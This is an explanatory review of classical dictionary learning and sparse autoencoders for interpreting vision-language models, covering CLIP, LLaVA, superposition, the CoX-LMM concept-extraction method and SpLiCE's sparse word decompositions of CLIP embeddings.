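# Classical dictionary learning and sparse autoencoders for interpreting vision-language models

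## Vision-language models and the idea of a dictionary of concepts

A vision-language model is a neural network that relates images and text. Some models match photographs with their captions, while others write captions or answer questions about pictures. Between input and output, they all work with vectors, which are lists of several hundred or several thousand unlabelled numbers. Dictionary methods try to make these vectors readable by reconstructing each one as a weighted sum of directions from a fixed set, called the dictionary. The hope is that each direction stands for one concept a person would recognise, such as a dog, snow or a striped pattern.

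The usual tool for building a dictionary is now the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small neural network that learns both the directions and how to compute the weights. Signal processing has had methods for the same job since the 1990s, chiefly matrix factorisation and sparse regression, and researchers applied both to vision-language models before SAEs became standard.

### Two kinds of vision-language model

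Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI built CLIP from two encoders, one for images and one for text. They trained both on 400 million captioned images so that each image's vector would be similar to that of its own caption and dissimilar to those of the other captions in the batch. A linear projection at the end of each encoder maps its output into a shared space, where the dot product of two vectors measures how well an image and a text match. In ViT-L/14, a widely used version, the image encoder splits the image into small square patches, processes them through 24 layers as vectors of 1,024 numbers, and projects the result into a shared space of 768 dimensions.

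CLIP, which produces no text, is used mainly for image and text retrieval and zero-shot classification, according to *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Lin, Basu and colleagues, 2025). In zero-shot classification, a user types category names and CLIP finds the closest one for each image.

A large multimodal model can write text because it joins an image encoder, often CLIP's, to a language model. The connector between them may be a few small network layers or a separate transformer that compresses the image features. The standard example is LLaVA, described in *Visual Instruction Tuning* by Liu, Li and colleagues (2023). CLIP's ViT-L/14 encoder turns the image into a grid of feature vectors, and one matrix converts each of them into a "visual token", a vector of the same length as the language model's word embeddings. The language model, Vicuna,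 then receives the visual tokens together with the words of the question. Liu and colleagues first trained the matrix alone on 595,000 image-caption pairs, then trained the matrix and the language model together on 158,000 examples of instructions and answers. The CLIP encoder stayed frozen throughout. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a survey, still treats LLaVA as the minimal template for this family, with a small multilayer network as the connector instead of a single matrix.

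The two designs offer different vectors to a researcher. From CLIP one can take the final image embedding or text embedding, each a summary of a whole picture or a whole sentence, or go inside the encoder and take the vector for one patch after one layer. A large multimodal model offers the encoder's patch features, the visual tokens that leave the connector, and the residual stream of the language model at every layer and for every token. The residual stream is the running vector for a token, to which each layer adds its output:

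hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + aₗ + mₗ

Here hₗ is the vector at layer l, aₗ is what the attention block adds, and mₗ is what the multilayer perceptron (MLP) adds. An MLP is two linear maps with a nonlinearity between them. Attention collects information from earlier positions in the sequence. The image comes before the caption, so the vector at the position where the model produces the word "dog" holds information about the picture as well as the sentence so far. *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues, 2024) relies on this to look for visual concepts in a word's vector from a deep layer. *Mechanistic Interpretability Meets Vision Language Models*, a 2025 review, describes experiments by Neo and colleagues on LLaVA in which the vectors at visual tokens also moved, layer by layer, towards words for the objects in their patches.

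### Why single neurons are poor units

The simplest way to read a vector is one number at a time. This would work without a dictionary if each neuron, meaning one coordinate of a layer, stood for one concept. A few neurons do behave like this. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh and colleagues (2021) found a CLIP neuron that responds both to pictures of Spider-Man and to the written word "spider".

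Such neurons are the exception. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, reports that individual neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. In *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025) looked for such neurons in CLIP's ViT-L/14 image encoder. They generated 500 images of coloured shapes using 16 features (five shapes, six colours and five positions). For each of 24,576 neurons, they took the 30 images that activated it most and checked which features those images shared. Neuron 563 in block 16 responded to circles, squares and the colour pink. A neuron in block 18 responded to pink shapes and black shapes, and one in block 22 responded to circles, pentagons and the middle of the image.

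The standard explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) with very small networks, one of which had to pass five features through two dimensions. When the features are sparse, so that only a few are present in any one input, the trained network gives each of the five its own direction. The directions overlap because two dimensions have room for only two directions at right angles. This overlap causes interference, meaning that a measurement along one direction also picks up part of any active feature whose direction overlaps with it. Sparsity limits the interference because two overlapping features seldom occur together. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) summarizes the regime as a chain of inequalities, with far fewer active features than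 neurons and far fewer neurons than features.

Polysemantic neurons in CLIP do not prove superposition, although Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues took them as proof. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that such neurons also appear when the feature directions are orthogonal but not aligned with the neurons. Each neuron then responds to a mixture of features. The neurons in the CLIP experiment were outputs of the MLP blocks, which enter the residual stream without a further nonlinearity, so little in the architecture favours those coordinates over a rotated set. The experiment did find that pairs of features sharing more neurons lay closer together in CLIP's output space and led to more misclassification, but the correlation was weak.

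Either way, the sensible unit is a direction rather than a neuron. If the features are merely rotated, a dictionary with as many directions as the vector has dimensions can hold them all, but under superposition the dictionary must be overcomplete, with more directions than dimensions.

### Rebuilding a vector from atoms

The basic statement of every dictionary method is

x ≈ Dz

where x is the model's vector, with p entries. D is the dictionary, a matrix whose k columns are the atoms, and each atom is a direction with p entries of its own. The code z is a list of k weights, which gives how much of each atom goes into x. The number of non-zero weights, written L0, measures sparsity.

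Suppose that x has three dimensions and the dictionary has four atoms: "dog" = (1, 0, 0), "snow" = (0, 1, 0), "child" = (0, 0, 1) and "sled dog" = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The dictionary is overcomplete, and "sled dog" overlaps with both "dog" and "snow". Let x = (3, 4, 2). Then

x = 5 × "sled dog" + 2 × "child"

which is an exact reconstruction with L0 = 2. But x also equals 3 × "dog" + 4 × "snow" + 2 × "child", again exactly, with L0 = 3. A method that prefers sparse codes returns the sled dog. Nothing in the arithmetic proves that this is how the model represents the picture; the preference for few atoms is an assumption about how networks store concepts. With real vectors the fit is never exact. Had x been (3.1, 3.9, 2), the code with 5 and 2 would have left a squared error of 0.02.

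The example also shows why finding a code takes more than checking how well each atom matches x. The dot product of x with "dog" is 3 and with "snow" it is 4, although both atoms have weight zero in the sparser code. To remove this interference, a solver has to set each atom's weight based on the part of x that the other atoms don't account for.

The choice of decoder matters even in one dimension. If one feature lies on the positive half of a line and another on the negative half, and they never occur together, a decoder can read the first by keeping the positive part and the second by flipping the sign and then keeping the positive part. According to Shi and colleagues, as such features become sparser, a decoder with this kind of nonlinearity recovers both almost perfectly, while every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. The gap widens with many features.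 In theoretical models, for a single linear map to recover every combination of active features, the layer's width must grow almost with the square of the number active at once. Sparse optimisation, which searches for the sparsest code that fits, can do this with a width that grows in proportion to that number, apart from a logarithmic factor. These guarantees assume that the feature directions are known, but in a trained network both the directions and the activations are unknown.

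### One objective under different constraints

To learn the dictionary, a researcher collects many vectors as the columns of a matrix X, with their codes as the columns of Z, and looks for the D and Z that minimise

‖X − DZ‖²

the sum of squared differences between the vectors and their reconstructions. On its own this problem has no single answer. Take any solution, mix the atoms with an invertible matrix R, and undo the mixing in the codes: DR and R⁻¹Z reconstruct the data exactly as well as D and Z did. A dictionary of recognisable concepts and a scrambled version of it get the same score. What separates them has to come from constraints.

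*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) showed that the main concept-extraction methods of the time all minimise this objective under different constraints. The methods it listed were K-means clustering, principal component analysis (PCA), non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) and the sparse autoencoder. Parekh and colleagues later added semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation (Semi-NMF).

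| Method | Constraint on the dictionary D | Constraint on the codes Z | What an atom is |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | none | one weight of 1 per vector, the rest 0 | the centre of a cluster |
| PCA | atoms orthogonal and of unit length | none | a direction of greatest variance |
| NMF | no negative entries | no negative weights | an additive part |
| Semi-NMF | entries of either sign | no negative weights | an additive part that can also lower coordinates |
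| SAE | usually unit length | a network computes them; few are non-zero | a column of the decoder's weights |

K-means assigns every vector to exactly one atom. The reconstruction is always a typical vector because it is the centre of a group of real ones, but a picture of a dog in the snow has to count as either "dog" or "snow". PCA, at the opposite extreme, gives practically every atom a non-zero weight in every vector. The Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem guarantees that no linear method reconstructs better with the same number of atoms, but the weights can be negative, and a negative amount of "dog" is hard to interpret. Fel and colleagues (2023) also note that PCA finds directions of variation, so if every image in a set of dog pictures shows a dog's head, the head hardly varies and PCA may miss it.

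NMF can combine several atoms per vector, but it only adds them, so they cannot cancel each other out. This favours atoms that behave like parts of a whole, and since they need not be orthogonal, they can overlap as superposition requires. Fel and colleagues compared the reconstruction error and sparsity of PCA, NMF and K-means on the second-to-last layer of ResNet50, an image classifier, fitting separate dictionaries for ten classes of image. The relative reconstruction error was 0.54 for PCA, 0.57 for NMF and 0.66 for K-means, and the share of weights equal to zero was 0, 44 and 95 per cent respectively. NMF was much sparser than PCA with only slightly more error, and they chose it for the rest of their work.

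Plain NMF cannot be applied to the residual stream, because the product of two nonnegative matrices is also nonnegative. If a coordinate of x is −3, the closest NMF can get is 0, which leaves a squared error of 9 whatever the atoms are. This problem does not arise with ResNet50, because the layer in question comes after a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The residual stream is a sum of attention and MLP outputs, each of which ends in a linear map, so its entries can be positive or negative, as can those of CLIP's embeddings. Adding a large enough constant to every coordinate would make all the numbers positive, but part of each code would then be used to reproduce the constant, and the atoms would depend on an arbitrary offset.

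Parekh and colleagues chose Semi-NMF for this reason. It drops the sign constraint on the atoms but keeps it on the weights, so each concept is still either absent or present to some degree. Because non-negative weights are not necessarily sparse, they also penalized the sum of the weights. This penalty requires a limit on the length of the atoms. Without one, the solver could halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction by doubling every atom and halving every weight.

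K-means, NMF and Semi-NMF treat the code as an unknown to solve for, whereas a sparse autoencoder computes it with an encoder, typically one linear layer followed by a nonlinearity. According to Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) in *Archetypal SAE*, sparse autoencoders are appealing in practice because they scale. Standard neural network software can train them on batches of data, which the classical methods are not naturally built for. The early classical dictionaries were also small. Researchers fitted one for each class of image, and only the combined dictionary had more atoms than the layer had dimensions.

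The common formulation covers only reconstruction. Fel and colleagues (2023) note that "grass" may be a good atom for reconstructing a classifier's vectors for photographs of St Bernards, yet play no part in its decision that the dog is a St Bernard. Atoms also come without names, so someone has to ground each one by finding the images or words most strongly associated with it.

### From sparse coding to vision-language models

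The idea goes back to sparse coding. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field approximated patches of natural photographs as sparse sums of learned atoms. The atoms were short, oriented edges, much like the patterns that cells in the primary visual cortex respond to. Dictionary learning then grew into a field of signal processing. Fel and colleagues (2025) trace its development through NMF at the turn of the century, the theory of compressed sensing, and K-SVD, a 2006 algorithm for fitting overcomplete dictionaries. In this period, researchers mostly applied dictionary learning directly to signals such as images, sound, and measurements.

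Interpretability researchers applied the same tools inside neural networks. In 2018 Been Kim and colleagues represented a concept as a direction in a classifier's vector space, but a person had to choose the concept and collect example images for it. ACE (2019) automated this by cutting the images of one class into segments, clustering the segments' vectors with K-means and taking the cluster centres as concepts. ICE (2021) replaced clustering with matrix factorisation, trying both PCA and NMF, and worked on feature maps, so it could show where a concept lay in the image. CRAFT (2023) applied NMF after the network had averaged over positions, which loses the location, and added a measure of how much each concept contributes to the classifier's output. All three methods dealt with image classifiers. For vision-language models, SpLiCE wrote CLIP's image embeddings as sparse sums of word embeddings,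 with a vocabulary as the dictionary, and in 2024 Parekh and colleagues factorised the residual stream of a large multimodal model, one word at a time.

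## Factorising what a captioning model represents for one word

CoX-LMM, a method from Parekh and colleagues, learns a small dictionary for the vectors from which a photo-captioning model predicts one chosen word, such as "dog". If the method works, the dictionary's atoms separate what the model represents about different dogs, such as their colour, their size or what they are doing.

They developed it mainly on DePALM, a captioning model. CLIP's ViT-L/14 encoder processes the photograph, a small transformer compresses the result into 10 visual tokens, and OPT-6.7B, a 32-layer language model from Meta, writes the caption. Training on captioned images updated only the small transformer, leaving the encoder and the language model frozen. The researchers focused on this design to understand why a frozen language model can handle images at all. They repeated the main tests on LLaVA-1.5, whose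 language model was trained further with images.

### From captioned photographs to twenty atoms

The photographs come from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with five human-written captions each. From roughly 120,000 training images, the method keeps those for which both the model's caption and a human caption contain the word "dog". The model's caption must contain the word so that there is a prediction of "dog" to study. The human caption makes it likely that the picture shows a dog, which helps when someone later tries to recognise a concept in the images. This leaves 3,693 training images for "dog", plus 161 images from a separate test set of 5,000. The other seven words in the main experiments have between 837 training images ("baby") and 3,317 ("train").

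The next step takes one vector from each image. A language model predicts each word at the position of the word before it, so if the caption begins "a dog", the vector comes from the position where the input is "a" and the output is "dog". If the word occurs several times, the method uses the first occurrence. For a term that the vocabulary splits into pieces, such as "traffic light", it uses the last piece. Parekh and colleagues chose the residual stream over the output of a single attention or MLP block because the stream holds everything the model has added up to that layer. In the main experiments they used layer 31, the last before the output step, where each vector has 4,096 numbers. The vectors for "dog" form a matrix X with 4,096 rows and 3,693 columns.

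Semi-NMF then looks for a dictionary D and codes Z that minimise

‖X − DZ‖² + λ‖Z‖₁

with non-negative weights and atoms no longer than 1. The second term is the penalty on the sum of the weights, and λ sets its strength. Parekh and colleagues used k = 20 atoms and λ = 1 throughout.

They solved the problem with a standard dictionary-learning routine from the software library scikit-learn, set to allow only non-negative codes. The routine finds the codes by coordinate descent, which adjusts one weight at a time while holding the others fixed. Let r be the part of x that remains after subtracting every other atom at its current weight. For an atom d of length 1, the best weight is

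z = max(0, d·r − λ/2)

The atom gets a non-zero weight only if its dot product with the remainder exceeds λ/2, and the penalty reduces that weight by λ/2.

The earlier toy example shows how this removes redundant atoms. There, x was (3, 4, 2), "sled dog" was (0.6, 0.8, 0), and "dog", "snow" and "child" each lay along one axis. Suppose λ = 1, all weights start at zero, and the solver begins with "sled dog". Its dot product with x is 5, so its weight becomes 4.5, and the remainder is (0.3, 0.4, 2). The dot products for "dog" and "snow" are now 0.3 and 0.4, below the threshold of 0.5, so their weights stay at zero. The weight for "child" becomes 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, and another round changes nothing. The solver has found the two atoms of the sparsest exact code, although each weight is 0.5 too low. The effect of λ = 1 depends on the length of the vector. It matters here, where x is about five units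 long, but would hardly affect a vector a hundred times longer.

The number of atoms, k, was a compromise between reconstruction and readability. Parekh and colleagues tried different values of k on four words and found that 20 was generally the smallest that at least halved the squared error compared with using no atoms. With no atoms, the reconstruction is zero and the error is the total squared length of the vectors, so a dictionary that just meets this criterion leaves half of that total unexplained. In a test on "dog" and "cat" with 10, 20, 30 and 50 atoms, the words attached to the atoms fitted the images about equally well, with a slight drop only for very small dictionaries. Larger dictionaries also had less repetition, but they leave more atoms for a person to inspect.

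For a word with about 3,000 images, the whole procedure took 10 to 15 minutes on one graphics card with 24 or 48 gigabytes of memory, and most of that time went into loading the model and extracting vectors. Extracting the same number of vectors from LLaVA took about 90 minutes on a larger card.

### Giving the atoms a meaning

The method grounds each atom in images and in words. For the images, it picks the five training images in which the atom has the largest weight. For the words, it uses the model's own output step. A language model ends with an unembedding matrix, W, which has one row for each item in the vocabulary. Multiplying W by the final vector gives every item a score, and the scores determine the probabilities for the next word. An atom is a direction in the same space as the residual stream, so multiplying W by the atom also gives every item a score. Parekh and colleagues took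 the 15 highest-scoring items and discarded any that were not English words, had fewer than three letters or were stop words such as "the". One atom in their conference slides has the words "black", "large" and "dark".

For "dog", the dictionary includes atoms for black dogs, brown dogs, long-haired dogs and small or puppy-like dogs. Other atoms correspond to dogs playing or running, groups of dogs, and a dog with a cat. One atom corresponds to hot dogs, which are in the data because their captions also contain the word "dog". The factorisation separated the food from the animal using only the model's vectors, without labels for any of these concepts.

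To describe a new image, the method takes its vector in the same way and solves for the code with D held fixed:

z(x) = the non-negative z that minimises ‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The description then consists of the atoms with the largest weights, each shown with its images and words. For one test photograph of a dog, the three strongest atoms stood for long hair, small dogs and black-and-white colouring. LLaVA's 576 visual tokens each correspond to one patch in a 24 by 24 grid, so the dot product of an atom with each token also gives a rough heat map of where in the picture the atom applies. This doesn't work for DePALM, whose 10 visual tokens no longer correspond to particular patches.

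Five images can make an atom look more consistent than it is. *Representational Difference Explanations* (2025), a paper on comparing vision models, points out that a concept may respond to several groups of images at different strengths, so the strongest examples need not reveal the other groups. Parekh and colleagues checked this by hand for four atoms in the "dog" dictionary. They labelled about 160 test images as showing a hot dog, a black dog, a brown or orange dog, or a bulldog. For each atom, they took all the images whose weight was more than half of the atom's maximum and defined specificity as the share of these with the expected label.

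| Atom | Specificity | What else activated it |
|---|---|---|
| Hot dog | 100% | nothing |
| Black dog | 93.3% | not described |
| Brown or orange dog | 76% | some dark-coloured dogs |
| Bulldog | 50% | toy and stuffed dogs |

The bulldog atom's top images included toys, so an attentive user could have noticed the mixture. Neither the top images nor the words for the brown-dog atom suggested dark dogs, so a user would have had no such clue. Parekh and colleagues suspect that common or distinctive concepts tend to get their own atoms, while rarer ones share. Four atoms are too few to establish this, and the researchers picked these four because they already knew the dictionary contained them. The check also doesn't count misses, so an atom that responded to only one black dog in ten would still score 100 per cent if it responded to nothing else.

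### How well the words fit the pictures

For a larger test, Parekh and colleagues used automatic scores, mainly CLIPScore, which is a rescaled cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for an image and a text. For each test image, they found the atom with the largest weight, joined up to ten of its words with commas, and scored that list against the image. They also used BERTScore, which compares texts by the similarity of their word vectors, to measure how close the atom's words came to the human captions. Because BERTScore was unreliable on bare lists of words, they had another language model, LLaMA-3-8B, turn each list into three phrases, and counted the phrase that matched a caption best.

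Both scores measure how well an atom's words suit an image, but not whether the atoms differ from one another. A dictionary of twenty atoms that all decode to "dog", "dogs" and "puppy" would score fairly well on every dog picture. The third measure, word overlap, measures this repetition. For two atoms with word sets T₁ and T₂, it is the share of the words in T₁ that also occur in T₂, and a dictionary's overlap is the average over all pairs. An overlap of 0.5 means that, on average, an atom shares half its words with another atom.

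Parekh and colleagues compared Semi-NMF with PCA and K-means, and with three simpler baselines. "Random words" keeps the Semi-NMF dictionary but swaps the words of each atom for random ones. "Noise images" runs the complete procedure on random noise instead of photographs. "Simple" involves no factorisation. Its dictionary consists of the longest vectors in X, and each test image gets the one closest to its own vector. These are the results for "dog" on DePALM:

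| Source of the words | CLIPScore | BERTScore | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.519 | 0.201 | – |
| Noise images | 0.425 | 0.306 | – |
| Simple | 0.546 | 0.346 | 0.371 |
| PCA | 0.559 | 0.353 | 0.004 |
| K-means | 0.599 | 0.398 | 0.501 |
| Semi-NMF | 0.610 | 0.405 | 0.086 |
| Human captions | 0.783 | 0.511 | – |

The strongest Semi-NMF atom has a CLIPScore about a third of the way from the floor set by random words to the practical ceiling set by human captions. Some of the gap to human captions is expected, because a caption describes the whole scene and an atom only one aspect of it.

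PCA's atoms share hardly any words, but their words fit the images poorly. For "bus", they do no better than random words (0.509 against 0.507). This may be partly because the method ranks atoms by the absolute size of their weights. In PCA a large weight can be negative, in which case the image lies in the opposite direction from the one that supplied the words. Low overlap alone is weak evidence of good atoms, because sets of random words would also have hardly any in common.

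K-means has the opposite weakness. Each of its atoms is an average of complete vectors that all lead to the word "dog", so every atom includes whatever those vectors share. Semi-NMF can represent the shared part with a few atoms and use the others for differences.

The advantage of Semi-NMF over K-means lies in this lower overlap and hardly at all in the fit between words and images. The larger set of results in Parekh and colleagues' appendix makes this clear. The CLIPScores for the other words were:

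| Word | Simple | K-means | Semi-NMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 0.667 | 0.645 | 0.634 |
| Train | 0.642 | 0.657 | 0.646 |
| Cat | 0.589 | 0.608 | 0.627 |
| Baby | 0.631 | 0.636 | 0.621 |
| Car | 0.605 | 0.602 | 0.614 |
| Cake | 0.631 | 0.657 | 0.628 |
| Bear | 0.651 | 0.680 | 0.660 |
| Average of 30 more nouns | 0.626 | 0.637 | 0.631 |

Of the eight words tested individually, K-means scored highest on four, Semi-NMF on three and Simple on one. Semi-NMF and K-means differed statistically significantly only on "cat", where Semi-NMF scored higher, and "cake", where K-means did. Simple's lead over Semi-NMF on "bus" was also significant. On LLaVA, Simple beat Semi-NMF on "bus" (0.619 against 0.591) and narrowly on "cat". Among the multi-word terms tested on DePALM, Simple clearly beat Semi-NMF on "traffic light" (0.664 against 0.634).

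A baseline that only looks up a stored vector can do this well because the layer is so close to the output. Decoding almost any vector there that leads to "bus" gives words related to buses, and such words suit any picture of a bus. The drawback of Simple is its higher overlap, which was 0.622 for "bus" compared with 0.177 for Semi-NMF. Across the 30 additional nouns, the average overlap was 0.443 for Simple, 0.452 for K-means and 0.156 for Semi-NMF.

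The comparison is also somewhat unfair to Semi-NMF. K-means and Simple describe an image with a single atom, so Parekh and colleagues scored only the strongest atom of every method. Semi-NMF can use several atoms at once, so the score leaves out what its other atoms contribute.

CLIP supplies both DePALM's image encoder and the score, which could make the evaluation circular. To test this, Parekh and colleagues repeated the analysis on two versions of DePALM with other encoders, one trained to classify ImageNet photographs and the other to fill in missing patches of images without any text or labels. For "dog", the scores were 0.611 and 0.602, against 0.610 with CLIP's encoder. Scores for "bus" and "cat" also stayed within about 0.01 of the originals, while "train" fell from 0.646 to 0.617 and 0.618. Many of the atoms were similar too. The scores therefore don't depend on having CLIP inside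 the captioning model, and much of the structure seems to arise in the language model. But CLIP still computed the scores in every version, and Parekh and colleagues list the flaws of the scoring models among the limitations of their work.

### Which layers the words can describe

The main results all come from layer 31. Parekh and colleagues also built dictionaries for "dog" and "cat" at every layer of OPT-6.7B and measured how well each atom's words matched its top images. In the early layers, the match was no better than with random words. The match improved noticeably between about layers 20 and 25, and they concluded that multimodal structure begins to appear there.

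A different explanation is that the structure is present earlier and the unembedding matrix can't read it. Reading intermediate vectors through this matrix is a known technique called the logit lens, which an anonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, introduced in 2020. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, set out what it leaves out. The residual stream is a running sum, so the model's final scores can be written as

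scores = W · norm(hₗ + all the updates from later layers)

where hₗ is the vector at layer l and "norm" is a rescaling step. The logit lens sets the later updates to zero. At layer 31 this changes little, but at layer 10 it discards most of the remaining computation, and the model may also represent the same feature along different directions at different depths. Belrose and colleagues found that the technique failed outright on some models. One was OPT-125M, a much smaller relative of the language model in DePALM. In more than half of its layers, the top word was often simply the input word.

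Newer work on visual tokens supports this. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) compared the vectors of visual tokens with a large store of vectors that the same language model had computed for words in real captions, and described each visual token by its nearest neighbours in the store. GPT-5 judged whether each description suited the image patch, and its judgements agreed substantially with those of human annotators. In nine models that the researchers assembled themselves, the unembedding matrix gave a suitable description for fewer than a quarter of the visual tokens in the lower layers, and for many more in the later layers of most models. With the stored vectors, the share was mostly between 60 and 85 per cent at every layer. The method also did better than the unembedding matrix on LLaVA-1.5.

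Krojer and colleagues studied the positions of image patches, whereas CoX-LMM uses the position where a word is predicted, so their result doesn't establish what the early layers hold at that position. It does show that the unembedding matrix's failure to produce matching words is poor evidence that visual meaning is absent. Parekh and colleagues observed that, in the early layers, the top images of different atoms were already well separated and only the words failed to match them. The rise around layer 20 may therefore mark the point where the vectors become readable as output words, with the visual distinctions already in place.

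Parekh and colleagues suggest replacing the plain unembedding with Belrose and colleagues' tuned lens, which learns a linear map and an offset for each layer to translate that layer's vectors into the form needed for the output step. This made intermediate predictions much more accurate in language models, but it is doubtful that it would help here. The tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output, so a better translation brings the words closer to what the model is about to write, which may not be what the vector represents about the picture. Krojer and colleagues tried the tuned lens on visual tokens and found no improvement over the plain version.

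The same concern applies to the atoms at layer 31. Apart from the rescaling step, the unembedding is linear, so if x ≈ Dz, the word scores for x are approximately the sum of the atoms' scores, each multiplied by its weight. An atom at this depth therefore contributes to the choice of the next word. "Dog" scores highest for every vector in the matrix, but the vectors differ in which other words score nearly as high. After "a", the model could also have continued with "black" or "large". An atom with the words "black", "large" and "dark" may thus represent the look of the animal or captions that nearly began "a black dog". The two usually occur together, because the photograph makes "black" a likely word, but an atom for something visible that captions seldom mention would be hard to find this way. Krojer and colleagues saw this problem in a picture that contained writing. At the patch showing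 the word "couch", their method returned "couch", while the unembedding matrix returned "potato", a plausible next word.

One experiment by Parekh and colleagues partly avoids this difficulty. They built a second "dog" dictionary from DePALM's visual tokens, using the first token in each image whose top output word was "dog". They found such a token in 1,752 images. Visual tokens come before the caption and cannot draw on it, yet several of the new atoms resembled those from the caption in both their images and their words. Concepts may therefore form while the language model processes the image and then pass to the position where it writes "dog". The experiment was small, and the researchers assessed the results by eye. It also still selects vectors that decode to "dog", so it depends partly on the unembedding matrix.

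### What a dictionary for one word leaves out

Each word has its own dictionary, so an atom for black dogs and an atom for black cats come from separate factorisations. The method does not connect them or test whether the model uses one direction for "black" in both cases. Parekh and colleagues name this as a limitation and propose learning concepts that several words share. In a follow-up from the same group, *Analyzing Fine-tuning Representation Shift for Multimodal LLMs Steering*, Khayatan, Shukor and colleagues (2025) note that one can extract vectors for a larger set of words at once. They also replaced Semi-NMF with K-means because it is simpler and its cluster centres are easy to add and subtract.

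The dictionaries are also small. Twenty atoms can span at most 20 of the 4,096 dimensions, and the 38 single-token nouns in the tests give only 760 atoms in total. Sparse autoencoders for multimodal models typically use larger dictionaries. *SAE++* (2026), for example, defines them as overcomplete, meaning they have more atoms than dimensions. CoX-LMM is meant to summarise how the vectors for one word differ, not to list everything a layer represents, and 20 atoms are few enough for a person to look at them all. However, such a small dictionary leaves a large remainder unexplained and produces mixed atoms, such as the one for bulldogs and toys.

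The choice of images also restricts the atoms to describing cases in which the model was right. If the model mentions a dog that isn't there, the human captions will normally not contain the word, so the image is excluded. If it misses a real dog, its own caption lacks the word, and the image is again excluded. One can still compute a code for a dog that isn't there, since this requires only that the model predicts the word, but no such case influenced the dictionary. The dictionary therefore leaves out the cases that matter most for understanding why a captioning model makes mistakes.

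In the CoX-LMM paper, Parekh and colleagues worked mainly with captioning, and they say that other kinds of multimodal model remain to be tested. They also didn't test whether the model uses the atoms. They state that their goal was to understand the representation, not to explain the output, and that one could add a method for estimating each concept's importance. Their scores show that an atom's words suit the images in which it is strong, but this would also be true of information that the model carries without using. *PatchLens* (2026), a paper on making interpretability tools accessible to non-experts, draws the same distinction for the logit lens, which shows what information is present in a vector but not what the model relies on. Finding out whether the black-dog atom matters would require removing it from the residual stream and checking whether the caption changes. Khayatan and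 colleagues later used differences between atoms to change a model's answers.

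## Writing CLIP embeddings as sparse sums of words

CoX-LMM learns its atoms first and then looks for words to describe them. CLIP allows the reverse order because its text encoder maps words into the same space as images. A researcher can use the vectors of a long list of words as the dictionary and solve only for the code. Every atom then has a name from the start, and the dictionary is the same each time. However, an image's vector may not be close to a sum of a few word vectors.

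*Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a general method. For each image, SpLiCE typically returns 5 to 20 words with positive weights. It needs no training or labelled images.

### A vocabulary as the dictionary

The words come from the captions of LAION-400M, a set of image-text pairs used to train many versions of CLIP. Bhalla and colleagues took the 10,000 most common single words and the 5,000 most common two-word phrases, such as "coffee", "silver" and "birthday party". They left out sexual and violent material, near-duplicates (pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.9) and phrases whose vector was almost the average of the vectors for their two words. Their main experiments used OpenCLIP's ViT-B/32, an open version of CLIP with a shared space of 512 dimensions, so the dictionary has about 29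 atoms per dimension.

As in Semi-NMF, the weights must be non-negative, because most concepts have no opposite. Even when a word has an antonym, CLIP doesn't embed the two in opposite directions. Across 71 pairs of antonyms, the average cosine similarity was 0.72, or 0.14 after the centring step described below, whereas exact opposites would have a similarity of −1. A negative weight on "wet" therefore wouldn't mean "dry", so the vocabulary has to contain both words.

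### The modality gap

CLIP's image and text vectors occupy separate regions of the shared space, a separation called the modality gap, which Liang and colleagues described in 2022. On COCO, Bhalla and colleagues measured an average cosine similarity of about 0.3 between two images and between two captions, but around zero between an image and a caption. Each modality's vectors form a cone, and the two cones point in different directions. A sum of word vectors with positive weights stays inside the words' cone, so no choice of positive weights would bring it close to an image vector.

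SpLiCE corrects for this by centring the vectors. It subtracts the average image vector from the image's vector and the average word vector from each word's vector, then rescales every result to length 1. The image average comes from COCO's training images and the word average from the vocabulary. After centring, all three average cosines are about zero. To return to CLIP's original space, SpLiCE rescales the finished sum of atoms to length 1, adds the image average back and rescales again.

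Bhalla and colleagues checked what the subtraction removes by decomposing the average image vector. The resulting terms were "flickr", "posed", "pics", "angle view" and "last post", which describe web photographs in general and hardly any particular content. But centring aligns only the averages of the image and text vectors. Their distributions can still differ in shape, a problem that later methods address.

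### Solving for the code

Let x be the centred image vector and D the matrix of centred word vectors. Ideally, one would look for the smallest number of words whose weighted sum has a cosine of at least 1 − ε with x. That search is impractical with 15,000 words, so SpLiCE minimises

‖x − Dz‖² + 2λ‖z‖₁

over non-negative z. This is the lasso, which uses the same kind of penalty as CoX-LMM. With D fixed, the problem is convex, so the solver cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. A penalty of about 0.2 to 0.3 gave 5 to 20 words on most datasets.

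As before, an atom gets a weight only if its dot product with the remainder exceeds a threshold, here λ, and the penalty reduces the weight by the same amount. This rule favours one word from a group of near-synonyms. Suppose x equals the "dog" vector and "puppy" has a cosine of 0.85 with "dog". "Dog" gets a weight of 1 − λ, which leaves λ times the "dog" vector. The dot product of this remainder with "puppy" is 0.85λ, which is below the threshold, so "puppy" gets zero although it fits the image almost as well. A missing word is therefore weak evidence that CLIP does not represent the concept. Such near-ties are probably common. *Enhancing Performance of Explainable AI Models with Constrained Concept Refinement* (2025), which describes an image classifier built on textual concepts, reports that CLIP's embeddings cluster so closely that the resulting feature matrix is far from orthogonal.

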